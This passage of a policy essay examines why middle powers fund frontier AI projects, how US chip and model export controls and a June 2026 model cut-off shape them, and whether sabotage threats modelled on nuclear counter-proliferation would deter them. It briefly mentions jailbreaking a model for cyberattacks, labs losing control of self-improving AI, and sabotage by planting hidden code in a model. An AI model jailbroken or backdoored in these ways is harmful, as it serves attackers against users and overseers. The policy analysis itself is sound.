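A government that trains an AI model can sell access to it, use it to make other industries more productive, or rent out the data centre when the training is over. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, do not earn money. Rostow counted access to industrial technology among the arguments for building them but thought the benefits to the civil economy "highly limited".

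Commerce probably explains the Emirati and Saudi projects better than any of Sagan's models. A report by the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, describes the Gulf states as trying to diversify their economies by using cheap energy and sovereign wealth to build computing capacity, much of which they would sell to customers in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia.

Prestige is the main alternative explanation. The Emirati government appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and aims to lead the world in the field by 2031, and Saudi officials set a target in 2020 of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI. Prestige explains the Emirates' Falcon models better than their data centres, since a state can earn income from data centres without training its own models.

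Security may also be a motive, because Washington has more reason to protect a country that hosts expensive American technology. G42's chairman is the Emirati national security adviser. Domestic politics explains less in these monarchies. Saudi Arabia's crown prince chairs both the sovereign wealth fund and Humain, so there is little sign of a laboratory persuading a reluctant ruler to back a project.

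South Korea and India also have commercial hopes. The South Korean government will take a stake in its frontier project so that the public can share any profits, and companies that join must match the public money. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that India's Sarvam plans a model with over a trillion parameters, priced at a fifth of what its global rivals charge. Such plans can start cheaply, as Kan and colleagues estimate that all the computing for Motif's latest model, including experiments, cost about $15 million.

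The commercial motive explains why so many governments fund AI, but it is a weaker reason to fund a frontier model. Free open models hold prices down, and a country with spare data centres may earn more by renting them to the leading companies. A government with only commercial goals might be content to do that. South Korean companies plan 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2029, and Kan and colleagues expect them to sell much of the capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI.

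A project that begins for economic reasons can still alarm a great power, because its purpose can change. South Africa's minister of mines authorised early research on nuclear explosives in 1971, and South African scientists said it was originally meant for peaceful uses such as mining. The programme later produced six bombs. Its first device was too large for an aircraft to carry, apparently because the designers had not consulted the military.

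An AI company can change direction much faster. SK Telecom has already supplied its model for defence uses, and the South Korean cybersecurity model is supposed to come from further training existing national models on security data. A model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for an intelligence agency. A commercial laboratory that automates its research could also lose control of the result, even if it never changes the model's purpose.

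American officials might also object to a foreign model because it takes customers from American companies, and call this a security problem. That would be a bad reason for sabotage, but a middle power might find it hard to tell whether an objection was really about security or about business.

Commercial projects are easier for great powers to tolerate than military ones. A company that wants foreign customers has to show them what its model can do, and it may accept outside audits to win their trust. A great power can also put pressure on the company without an attack, by threatening its access to markets.

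### What an offer of access would reveal

Suppose Washington offered South Korea ten years of guaranteed access to the best American AI model, including for military use. South Korean users would get each new version on the same day and at the same price as Americans. We could then learn a good deal from how Seoul treated its own project about why it wanted one.

| Main motive | Response to the offer | What happens to the national project |
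|---|---|---|
| Fear of another state | Accepts if it trusts the guarantee | Shrinks to a backup |
| Fear of dependence on the supplier | Asks for the model weights and the right to run them without permission | Continues until it has them |
| Domestic interests | Accepts | Continues with a new justification |
| Prestige | Declines, or accepts quietly | Continues, perhaps with more publicity |
| Commerce | Compares the price and asks about resale | Moves to applications if the terms are good |

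A refusal alone would be hard to interpret. Pride may explain why France declined the Polaris missiles that Britain accepted, but de Gaulle also had practical reasons to doubt that France would really control American missiles tied to NATO.

A refusal might also mean that the offer was worth little. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". If that gap is small, a government might turn down guaranteed access whatever its motive.

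Washington could learn more about Seoul's motives by varying its offer. If it gave Seoul the model weights and Seoul continued the project at the same scale, fear of being cut off could not be the main reason for it. If Seoul quietly ended the project once the same laboratories had equally generous funding for other work, the main reason was probably domestic interests. A government concerned with status should care more about a visible share in building the next model than about a discount.

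The events of 2026 were a weak version of this test. Washington restored access to its models, but South Korea still announced its frontier project afterwards. Because restored access is not guaranteed to last, a lasting fear of dependence explains the decision about as well as the momentum of an existing programme does.

If Washington credibly offered all of these countries an American model, the Gulf states would probably accept most readily, provided they could keep selling computing capacity. Israel would take the model but keep a smaller military programme, and India would keep funding models for its languages. South Korea would bargain for the weights. France might well use the American model in its ministries and keep supporting Mistral, much as it relied on American protection in the 1950s while building its own bomb.

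## Controlling entry through access to chips and models

Besides offering access to change what a government wants, the United States can restrict what that government is able to build, because American law covers most of the chips and the best models that an entrant would need. Denying these inputs works even without a threat. If a laboratory in Riyadh cannot buy chips, it cannot carry out its training run, whatever the Saudi government believes about American resolve.

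A supplier can also combine denial with deterrence, as the United States does in its policy towards the Gulf. If Washington sells chips on condition that the buyer keeps them away from China, the buyer may comply for fear of losing the next delivery. This is deterrence through an economic threat rather than a military one.

### Why governments can control chips

Nvidia designs most of the AI chips sold outside China, and a handful of other American companies design most of the rest. Nearly all of these companies rely on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which uses lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Three firms, two of them South Korean, supply most of the advanced memory the chips need. A country trying to replace this supply chain would need many years and would probably fail.

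Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology. It can therefore require a licence for a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi.

A seller loses much of its control over a chip after delivering it. A model developer keeps control for longer if it keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only over the internet, because it can then cut off any customer within minutes.

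### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule divided countries into three tiers. The top tier, made up of the United States and 18 close allies, including France, Britain, Japan and South Korea, faced no national limit on chips. The bottom tier, which included China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, could expect to be refused export licenses. Most countries, including India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, were in the middle tier.

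Each country in the middle tier had an allocation of about 50,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2027. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, officials would presume in favour of granting a licence until a country had used up its allocation, and would then refuse further licences. A government could double its allocation by signing a security agreement with Washington. Small orders did not count towards the allocation.

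Companies could buy more if BIS approved them in advance. An American or allied cloud company with this status could build in middle-tier countries as long as at least three-quarters of its computing capacity stayed in the top tier and no more than 7 per cent went to any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep half of their capacity at home. Approved companies had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting, report regularly on their chips, and let American officials inspect.

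According to BIS, the rule also added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights. The control's threshold was 10²⁶ training operations.

Fifty thousand H100s could finish the 10²⁶-operation run described earlier in about two months. India's allocation would have been enough for one such run if the government had taken chips away from everyone else, but not enough to keep up with the leaders for three years. The rule would have slowed middle-tier countries but not the allies in the top tier, which included some of the most likely entrants.

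The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, 48 hours before exporters had to comply, according to the research firm Kharon. Officials called it burdensome and promised a simpler replacement, which did not appear for a year and a half. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted in early 2026 that BIS was not enforcing the old rule but had still not formally repealed it.

### The Gulf agreements

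President Trump visited the Gulf the same week and announced large AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. An early version of the Emirati deal would have let the country import 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. Who owned the chips mattered more than the total, because the US government can give orders to an American company in Abu Dhabi.

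The security terms built on a 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion, G42 had removed its Huawei equipment and sold its holdings in Chinese companies. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes how a later partnership between the US and Emirati governments added security standards, audits and joint oversight. In return, the Trump administration promised access to chips for as long as the Emirates kept to the terms, and in spring 2026 officials called this promise "ironclad". In November 2025, Washington approved up to 35,000 advanced chips each for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, and required security measures and regular reports. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia had both agreed to invest in the United States.

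The Commerce Department considered turning this approach into a general rule. Under a draft that Freifeld described for Reuters in March 2026, foreign firms could have obtained up to 100,000 chips only if their government gave Washington assurances. For 200,000 or more, the department considered requiring the foreign country to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. It withdrew the draft that month, which a former official attributed to disagreements inside the administration (Republic World, 2026).

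The Emirates gained better access to chips without a general rule. In July 2026 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences for AI chips bought by the Emirati government, by G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, and by American companies in the country (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). As reasons, the department cited Emirati help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that the Emirates became the first Arab country in one of the most trusted American export groups. The country's flagship AI firm also plans to become an American company, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

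In eighteen months the Emirates went from a hard cap on chip purchases to buying freely, largely because American officials came to see them as loyal and useful. Chips had become a reward, which a government could presumably lose by being disloyal. The Emirates therefore have a reason to stay close to Washington even if no one threatens them.

American officials can check compliance by counting servers, comparing serial numbers with delivery records and reading the operator's reports. These methods are suited to finding missing chips, but they reveal much less about what the remaining chips are computing. Chavez notes that the terms so far mostly guard against diversion, in which chips are passed to forbidden users. An Emirati laboratory that trained a frontier model on well-guarded chips would apparently not violate the terms.

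### The rules in force in December 2026

BIS replaced the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. The new rule repeals most of the old one, including the control on model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also restores an earlier list of countries where AI chip sales require a licence and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these five countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Sales to buyers there with an American headquarters or parent company do not require a licence, but the exporter must report them.

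| Buyers in | Under the Diffusion Rule | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France, Britain, Japan, South Korea | No national cap | No country-based licence |
| India, Israel | About 50,000 H100-equivalents to 2027, with exceptions | No country-based licence |
| United Arab Emirates | The same cap | No licence for the government and approved companies |
| Saudi Arabia | The same cap | Licence required |
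| Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil, Thailand, Indonesia | The same cap | Licence required, except for American-owned buyers |

The other main change concerns renting chips. Since 2009 BIS had held that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, which would take more than ten years to complete the 10²⁶-operation run.

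Compliance depends heavily on data centres and chip exporters, which must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after buying the chips, and operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between linked sites. But a customer can hide its owners behind several shell companies, and BIS has few officers abroad to check.

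These rules are aimed at China. They require a French cloud company to turn away large Chinese customers, but they do not limit how many chips it may buy to train a French frontier model. Of the states that could plausibly train a frontier model by 2030, only Saudi Arabia still needs a licence to buy chips because of its location.

### The June 2026 cut-off

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos was available to selected organisations, and Fable was a version with more safeguards for the general public. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

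Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" Fable, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards, and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair process set out in law.

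Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it was extending access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to Winter-Levy and colleagues. Some of these organisations were using the model to find weaknesses in their own systems, and they lost access without warning.

The government relented in stages, starting with American customers. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick's letter about the decision referred to an attached list of approved users, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

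OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models the same day, but only to about 20 partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the US government had approved each of them by name. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company was limiting the release at the government's request and did not want this to become the long-term default. Winter-Levy and colleagues write that the administration "appeared to strong-arm" the company.

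Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable returned the next day. The government later dropped the limits on GPT-5.6 too. Alongside the reversal, and possibly in exchange for it, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities early access to future models for testing. It also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

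*The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports strong reactions from allied politicians. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls the infrastructure can unplug it. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

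These allies were on good terms with the US government but lost access because of its dispute with an American company. This is in some ways worse than a sanction, which a government can hope to avoid by behaving well. Chavez points out that the order named no country or organisation and applied to every foreign national at once.

After the order, many politicians called for European models, and South Korea announced its cybersecurity model and then its frontier project. But leaders at the G7 summit a few days after the order reportedly discussed a channel to restore access for "trusted partners", and EU officials later repeated the request. Chavez takes this as a sign that allies mainly want access on better terms. They may want both access and their own models, since a government trying to build a model still needs one to use in the meantime.

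Buying from a European company would not have solved the problem. On 3 June, before the cut-off, the European Commission had proposed a package that aims to triple data centre capacity in five to seven years and would reserve some sensitive public contracts for providers free of foreign control. But a European-owned service may still run on American chips and models, which Washington can cut off.

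Chavez would rather have Washington restrict itself. The US government would cut off a trusted partner only for listed reasons, such as stealing model weights or diverting chips, and would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem. Essential services such as health care would keep running. Congress would eventually write these limits into law, because an administration could abandon its promise overnight and would still have the power to cut off supply. GPS, the American satellite navigation system, is a partial precedent. Washington stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000 and later committed to building satellites that cannot degrade it. An equivalent promise for AI would be much harder to make, because American officials want to be able to withdraw a dangerous model.

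### Britain and the McMahon Act

Congress cut off an ally in a similar way in 1946. British scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs, and President Roosevelt had promised Winston Churchill that cooperation would continue after the war. But the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor, banned sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country. The act was not aimed at Britain, and McMahon later said he had not known about the wartime promises.

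A small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb in January 1947, and Britain tested it in October 1952. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos brought home much of what they knew about the design, but the country had to build its own reactors and plutonium plant. The cut-off surely slowed this work, though nobody can say by how much.

Britain was already moving towards its own atomic bomb before Congress passed the McMahon Act. Its military chiefs had asked for one in 1945, and ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium that December, months before the Act. Many British leaders already assumed that a great power should have the bomb. The Act removed the main alternative, a share in a joint programme, and made it much harder to argue against an independent weapon.

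In 1958, Congress allowed the United States to give nuclear help to allies that had already made substantial progress. Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb by then, so it regained access to American nuclear secrets by becoming a nuclear power. If Washington shared its best AI models mainly with countries that could nearly match them, every ally would have the same reason to try to develop models that good.

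### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India's nuclear test in 1974, which used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, showed that one careless supplier could undo the caution of the others. The following year, seven supplier countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began the London meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 its members published common guidelines, which listed items they would export only under international inspection and called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own export laws.

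The two superpowers belonged to the same group, so a buyer could not easily play one off against the other. No such group exists for AI. The United States can press Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to follow its chip rules, but China is the main target of those rules and not a party to them.

In the 1970s France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to both South Korea and Pakistan, and Washington pressed to have both sales cancelled. South Korea depended on American troops and on foreign loans for its civilian reactors, so it had a lot to lose, and it gave up its plant. Pakistan lost its French plant too but turned to uranium enrichment, using centrifuge designs that the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Its agents bought many of the parts from European companies, including parts that export lists did not yet cover. Losing the French plant probably delayed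 the Pakistani bomb, but it did not reduce Pakistan's fear of India.

Argentina is a clearer case of provocation, in which US export controls meant to limit its nuclear options led it to develop enrichment itself. A 1978 US law stopped exports of enriched uranium to countries that refused inspection of all their nuclear sites, including Argentina. Argentina then began to build an enrichment plant in secret, and announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium.

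Denial nearly always causes some delay. It is most likely to provoke a state that has skilled people, had come to rely on the supply, and can find another way to get what it lost. Britain and Argentina met all three conditions. Denial is more likely to end a project if the state also fears losing something else, as South Korea did, or if the missing item is very hard to replace.

By this reasoning, withdrawing models while continuing to sell chips is the worst combination for a country that wants to prevent entry. A government that loses access to the models has a reason to build its own, and it can use the chips to do so. The United States did roughly this in 2026. It cut off foreign users of the best models in June, made chips easier for the Emirates to buy in July, and left France and South Korea free to order as many as they could afford. Brookings argues that the June order also undermined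 the administration's programme to export American AI, because it strengthened the case for national alternatives. The officials who wrote the order were worried about cyberattacks and probably were not thinking about new entrants.

### Whether denial makes deterrence unnecessary

If Washington can decide which countries have enough chips to train a frontier model, it may not need to threaten them. It could reserve threats for China, which is building its own chips, and use export licences to limit other countries' access. This is attractive because refusing a licence causes no deaths and is easy to reverse, but it depends on three assumptions.

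A government that is refused American chips has other options, though none is as good as buying from Nvidia. It can turn to China, which has few chips to spare for now. It can also rent computing power in a third country through a company that hides its ownership, or start from an open model and use fewer chips. The longer Washington refuses to sell, the more customers a rival supplier can count on, and the sooner that supplier can afford to expand.

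The argument also assumes that chips stay under control after delivery. Quartz (2026) reports that AI chips passed through a gap in the controls on China in the year after the Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. One person in the supply chain put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Nvidia said the gap did not affect it, because the Commerce Department had told it directly that it needed licences. CyberScoop mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have gone to China. Smuggling on this scale would easily supply a small national project.

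Chips that a country owns lawfully are a bigger problem for controlling entry than smuggled ones. Nvidia has promised South Korea more than 260,000 chips. Once they arrive, they could in theory carry out about twenty of the 10²⁶-operation runs at once, and they would keep working for years even if Washington stopped all further sales. South Korea would fall behind the frontier as its chips aged, but it could still build a model that American officials considered dangerous. Washington has much more control over chips that American companies own and operate abroad, because it can order those companies to refuse a customer.

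Finally, the supplier must be willing to cut off an ally. The June order showed that Washington can cut off users of a model, at least for 18 days. Cutting off chips would be harder. If Washington banned sales to South Korea, Nvidia would lose a large customer, and Seoul could retaliate by withholding the memory that Nvidia needs. The Trump administration has also been reluctant to lose sales even to China. In December 2025 it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a fairly advanced Nvidia chip, in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. An ally may therefore reasonably doubt that Washington would give up sales to it.

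The three assumptions hold best for Saudi Arabia, which needs licences, has few experienced engineers and hosts much of its planned capacity for American companies. They are weakest for South Korea and France. Denial could therefore keep some states from entering at all, but mostly those that would have struggled anyway.

Timing is another difficulty. To keep a capable ally from training a frontier model, Washington would have to refuse it chips a year or more in advance, before there was any sign of a frontier project. Cancelling the next shipment would not affect a training run that had already begun, so American officials would have to persuade the ally's government to stop, threaten it, or attack the data centre.

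## Whether a threat made for a superpower works against a middle power

The best-known proposal for dealing with a project that export controls can no longer stop is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat to disable a rival's bid for AI dominance. For such a threat to work against a middle power, six things have to be true:

1. The great power sees the entrant's project as a grave danger.
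2. It can observe the project well enough to know when to act.
3. It can disable the project.
4. It would accept the cost of doing so.
5. The entrant believes all this.
6. The entrant will be safe if it refrains.

If all six hold, the entrant should give up its project. Strictly speaking, only the entrant's beliefs matter, because a bluff works as well as a real threat until someone tests it. But governments look for evidence before they abandon an expensive plan, and most of that evidence concerns the great power's motives and means.

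A made-up example shows why a good chance of sabotage may not deter a government. Suppose a frontier project uses resources worth 10 units of national benefit and yields 30 units if it succeeds. If the chance of sabotage is 50 per cent, the expected gain is 15 − 10 = 5, so the government goes ahead. At 70 per cent, the expected gain is 9 − 10 = −1, so it gives up, provided that giving up does the country no harm. If going without the model would leave the country exposed to an enemy, a loss of 5, the government builds anyway, because it expects to lose only 1 by building.

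The great power can also add a punishment. If sabotage is only 50 per cent likely but comes with the loss of military protection worth 20, the expected result falls to −5. This punishment partly answers an objection from the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, who pointed out that a state loses its programme whether it halts or is attacked, so it may as well try. A middle power often has more to lose than its programme, since it may rely on the great power for defence or trade. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the objection that threats are useful even against a state that races on, because it must spend money protecting its data centres.

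The answer varies widely by country, as four examples show. France is an American ally with nuclear weapons, and South Korea is an ally without them. India has nuclear weapons but no alliance with either superpower. The United Arab Emirates hosts many American-run chips.

### Whether the project looks dangerous

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article on MAIM, says that Washington must promise retaliation against "any rival destabilizing AI project". A French or South Korean project would probably not count as a rival's, and it might not be destabilising either. Delaney points out that the gap between two countries' AI matters more than whether one of them passes a threshold first. A country a year behind the United States cannot use AI to dominate it.

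Washington would have more reason to worry about a loss of control, or about Chinese spies stealing a model from a poorly guarded French laboratory. Both dangers are real, but countries usually respond to an ally's poor security by helping to improve it.

The Chinese government has less reason to trust these four countries, but it may not be very alarmed. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which applying AI widely is as important as having the best model. If these experts do not expect American laboratories to overwhelm China soon, they probably do not expect Mistral to do so either.

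India is the most likely exception, because it fought a war with China in 1962 and a deadly border clash in 2020. Even a model well behind the frontier could help Indian hackers or missile designers. China might also worry about the data centres in Abu Dhabi, but mainly because they extend American computing power.

A project can come to seem more or less dangerous without changing. President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s", according to an adviser quoted in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000). In 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, wrote the first thorough American study of the consequences of a Chinese bomb. He concluded that the bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia, because American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons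 could not reach the United States. He correctly expected Chinese leaders to remain cautious.

Johnson's study weakened the case for an attack, but McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought it understated the political consequences. A similar study of a South Korean frontier model would probably reassure Washington more easily, because South Korea is an ally.

### Seeing the project and drawing a line

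A great power also has to know what the entrant is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that even the superpowers will struggle to follow each other's progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less computing power than its American rivals. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report, or in one of many laboratories they were not watching closely.

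Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI program could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new kind of model and fail to act in time. Spying also encourages secrecy, because an agent who can monitor a laboratory can usually steal from it too.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect fully automated AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice, and they want inspections and devices that verify where chips are. Their answer is a good reason not to blame MAIM for the poor information, but a threat against a rival's AI project still depends on knowing what the rival is doing.

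Middle powers are easier to watch in one respect because they have few serious laboratories. Anyone can also test the models that companies publish for South Korea's national AI tournament. But a national project can be hard to spot because it can fit inside an ordinary commercial data centre, and intelligence agencies may have more urgent targets. Burr and Richelson describe a similar problem in the 1960s, when the United States had limited satellite coverage of China's nuclear sites because photographing the Soviet Union came first.

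The United States would know the most about the Emirates, through the American operators there. It would know roughly how many Nvidia chips France, South Korea and India had bought, but less about how they used them. A project that used India's scattered public chips might be hard to notice until someone gathered them in one place. China would have to rely more on spies and hackers to monitor all four countries.

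Even a great power that can see everything its rivals are doing must decide what it will not accept. Critics say that MAIM lacks clear red lines, meaning thresholds that would trigger an attack. Delaney notes that a state could enlarge its data centres and training runs gradually, so that its rivals never have an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a fully automated "intelligence recursion" as the red line. David Abecassis, another critic, worries that such a recursion could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals too little time to respond.

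Hendrycks and Khoja reply that inspections would let states agree on earlier lines, and that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair point, though rivals may have held back for other reasons. An attack on a power grid is also plainly hostile, whereas many companies train models every day.

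Vague threats are especially unsuitable for a middle power. Hendrycks and Khoja expect detailed talks between states to make the lines clearer over time. Washington and Beijing have begun such talks, but these include none of the four countries. The proposed line also moves as AI improves. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already be an early stage of AI improving itself. If American companies automate more of their research, Washington will find it awkward to tell Paris that the same practice justifies sabotage.

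### What happened when states attacked nuclear programmes

The nuclear record gives some idea of when governments carry out such attacks. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times between 1941 and about 2012 that countries targeted the nuclear facilities or materials of states without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars already under way. For example, British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station in the 1980s.

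The United States came close to attacking China's nuclear facilities in peacetime. Kennedy wondered aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could take out the facilities, according to the director of his arms control agency. After the Soviet Union declined to help, Robert Johnson's second study, in April 1964, compared an American air raid, an air raid by Chinese nationalists on Taiwan, sabotage by agents inside China, and a parachute drop of about 100 nationalist commandos.

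None of the options for attacking China's nuclear program looked good. An American air raid would have needed many flights, and the Chinese Nationalists could not manage one alone. The United States had no suitable agents in China. Commandos might have done serious damage, but China could have retaliated against Taiwan. Even a successful attack would have delayed the program by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground. Robert Johnson of the State Department saw a real advantage in removing India's and Japan's reasons to build bombs, but thought the threat from China too small to justify the risks. President Johnson also wanted to avoid a confrontation before the November election.

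American intelligence expected China to build a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium. Robert Johnson thought saboteurs might destroy the plant at Baotou, but that would have left the enrichment plant at Lanzhou standing.

Israel was willing to act in 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes and international inspectors monitored it, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin feared that Saddam Hussein would use it to make several bombs. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq then put much more effort into secret uranium enrichment, and by the 1991 Gulf War it had facilities that the United States did not know about. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq want one more.

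Israel discovered Syria's reactor at al-Kibar, which North Korea had helped build, before it was running. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the raid would be easy but feared "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning. Israel carried out the raid itself in September 2007. Few governments protested, and Syria bulldozed the ruins.

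Iran was a harder target because its programme was spread over several sites, some deep underground. In June 2025 Israel bombed them for days, and American aircraft then dropped their heaviest conventional bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. Afterwards, inspectors could not account for around 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

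These cases are better evidence that states will attack than that threats deter. Israel attacked Syria without warning, so Syria had no threat to respond to. Iran kept enriching uranium through more than a decade of threats, although they may have helped keep it from building a weapon. Looking only at attacks also leaves out any case where a threat fully worked, because no attack followed.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) statistically tested which circumstances made countries more likely to attack another country's nuclear facilities or seriously consider it, using every instance from 1941 to 2000. States were more likely to do either if they had fought the other country before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two had opposed foreign policy interests.

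The estimated effect of past violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore roughly 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is clearly positive but its size is very uncertain. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same numbers. This confirms the arithmetic, but serious plans to attack nuclear sites are so rare that a few cases can strongly influence the result.

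Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. This seems to conflict with the histories, in which Bush and the Indian leaders who called off a raid on Pakistan in the 1980s worried about condemnation. The discrepancy may arise because the study groups attacks together with serious plans. Fear might do little to stop leaders from planning an attack but still stop them from carrying it out.

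The pattern gives little reason to expect an American attack on any of the four countries. France, South Korea and India are democracies that have not been at war with the United States in modern times, and the Emirates are autocratic but friendly. Fuhrmann calls it "unthinkable" that the United States would have bombed British nuclear sites in the early 1950s. A Chinese attack is easier to imagine, because China has a history of violence with India and fought in South Korea in the 1950s. But India has nuclear weapons, and South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States.

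### Disabling a project and paying for it

Middle powers are easier targets than superpowers. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A middle power's project might depend on one or two data centres, as Iraq's nuclear programme depended on Osirak. But an attacker would have to act before training finished, because engineers can copy a finished model to another country in hours.

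An attacker also has options short of bombing. Delaney lists launching cyberattacks on training runs and secretly hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections. A saboteur could insert hidden code into a model or claim to have done so. Either could make the owner afraid to use the model for military work. Both superpowers could probably do some of this to any of the four countries.

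The United States could simply give orders to the American operators in the Emirates. That would cost some money and lose some goodwill, and Emirati leaders know Washington could do it. Cutting off parts and software updates would work only slowly against a South Korean project that owned its chips.

An open attack on South Korea would make no sense for Washington, which has troops there to defend it and needs its memory chips. Attacking France would break NATO and risk a confrontation with a nuclear power. India could retaliate too, and Washington wants its help against China. Secret sabotage would be less risky, but an ally that discovered it might never trust American technology again.

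China would risk war with the United States if it bombed a data centre in South Korea or an American-operated one in Abu Dhabi. An attack on France would risk war with NATO. India has no such ally, but attacking it could start a war between two nuclear states with a disputed border. Cyberattacks are more plausible against all four, but they would probably delay work by weeks or months, which a determined government could accept.

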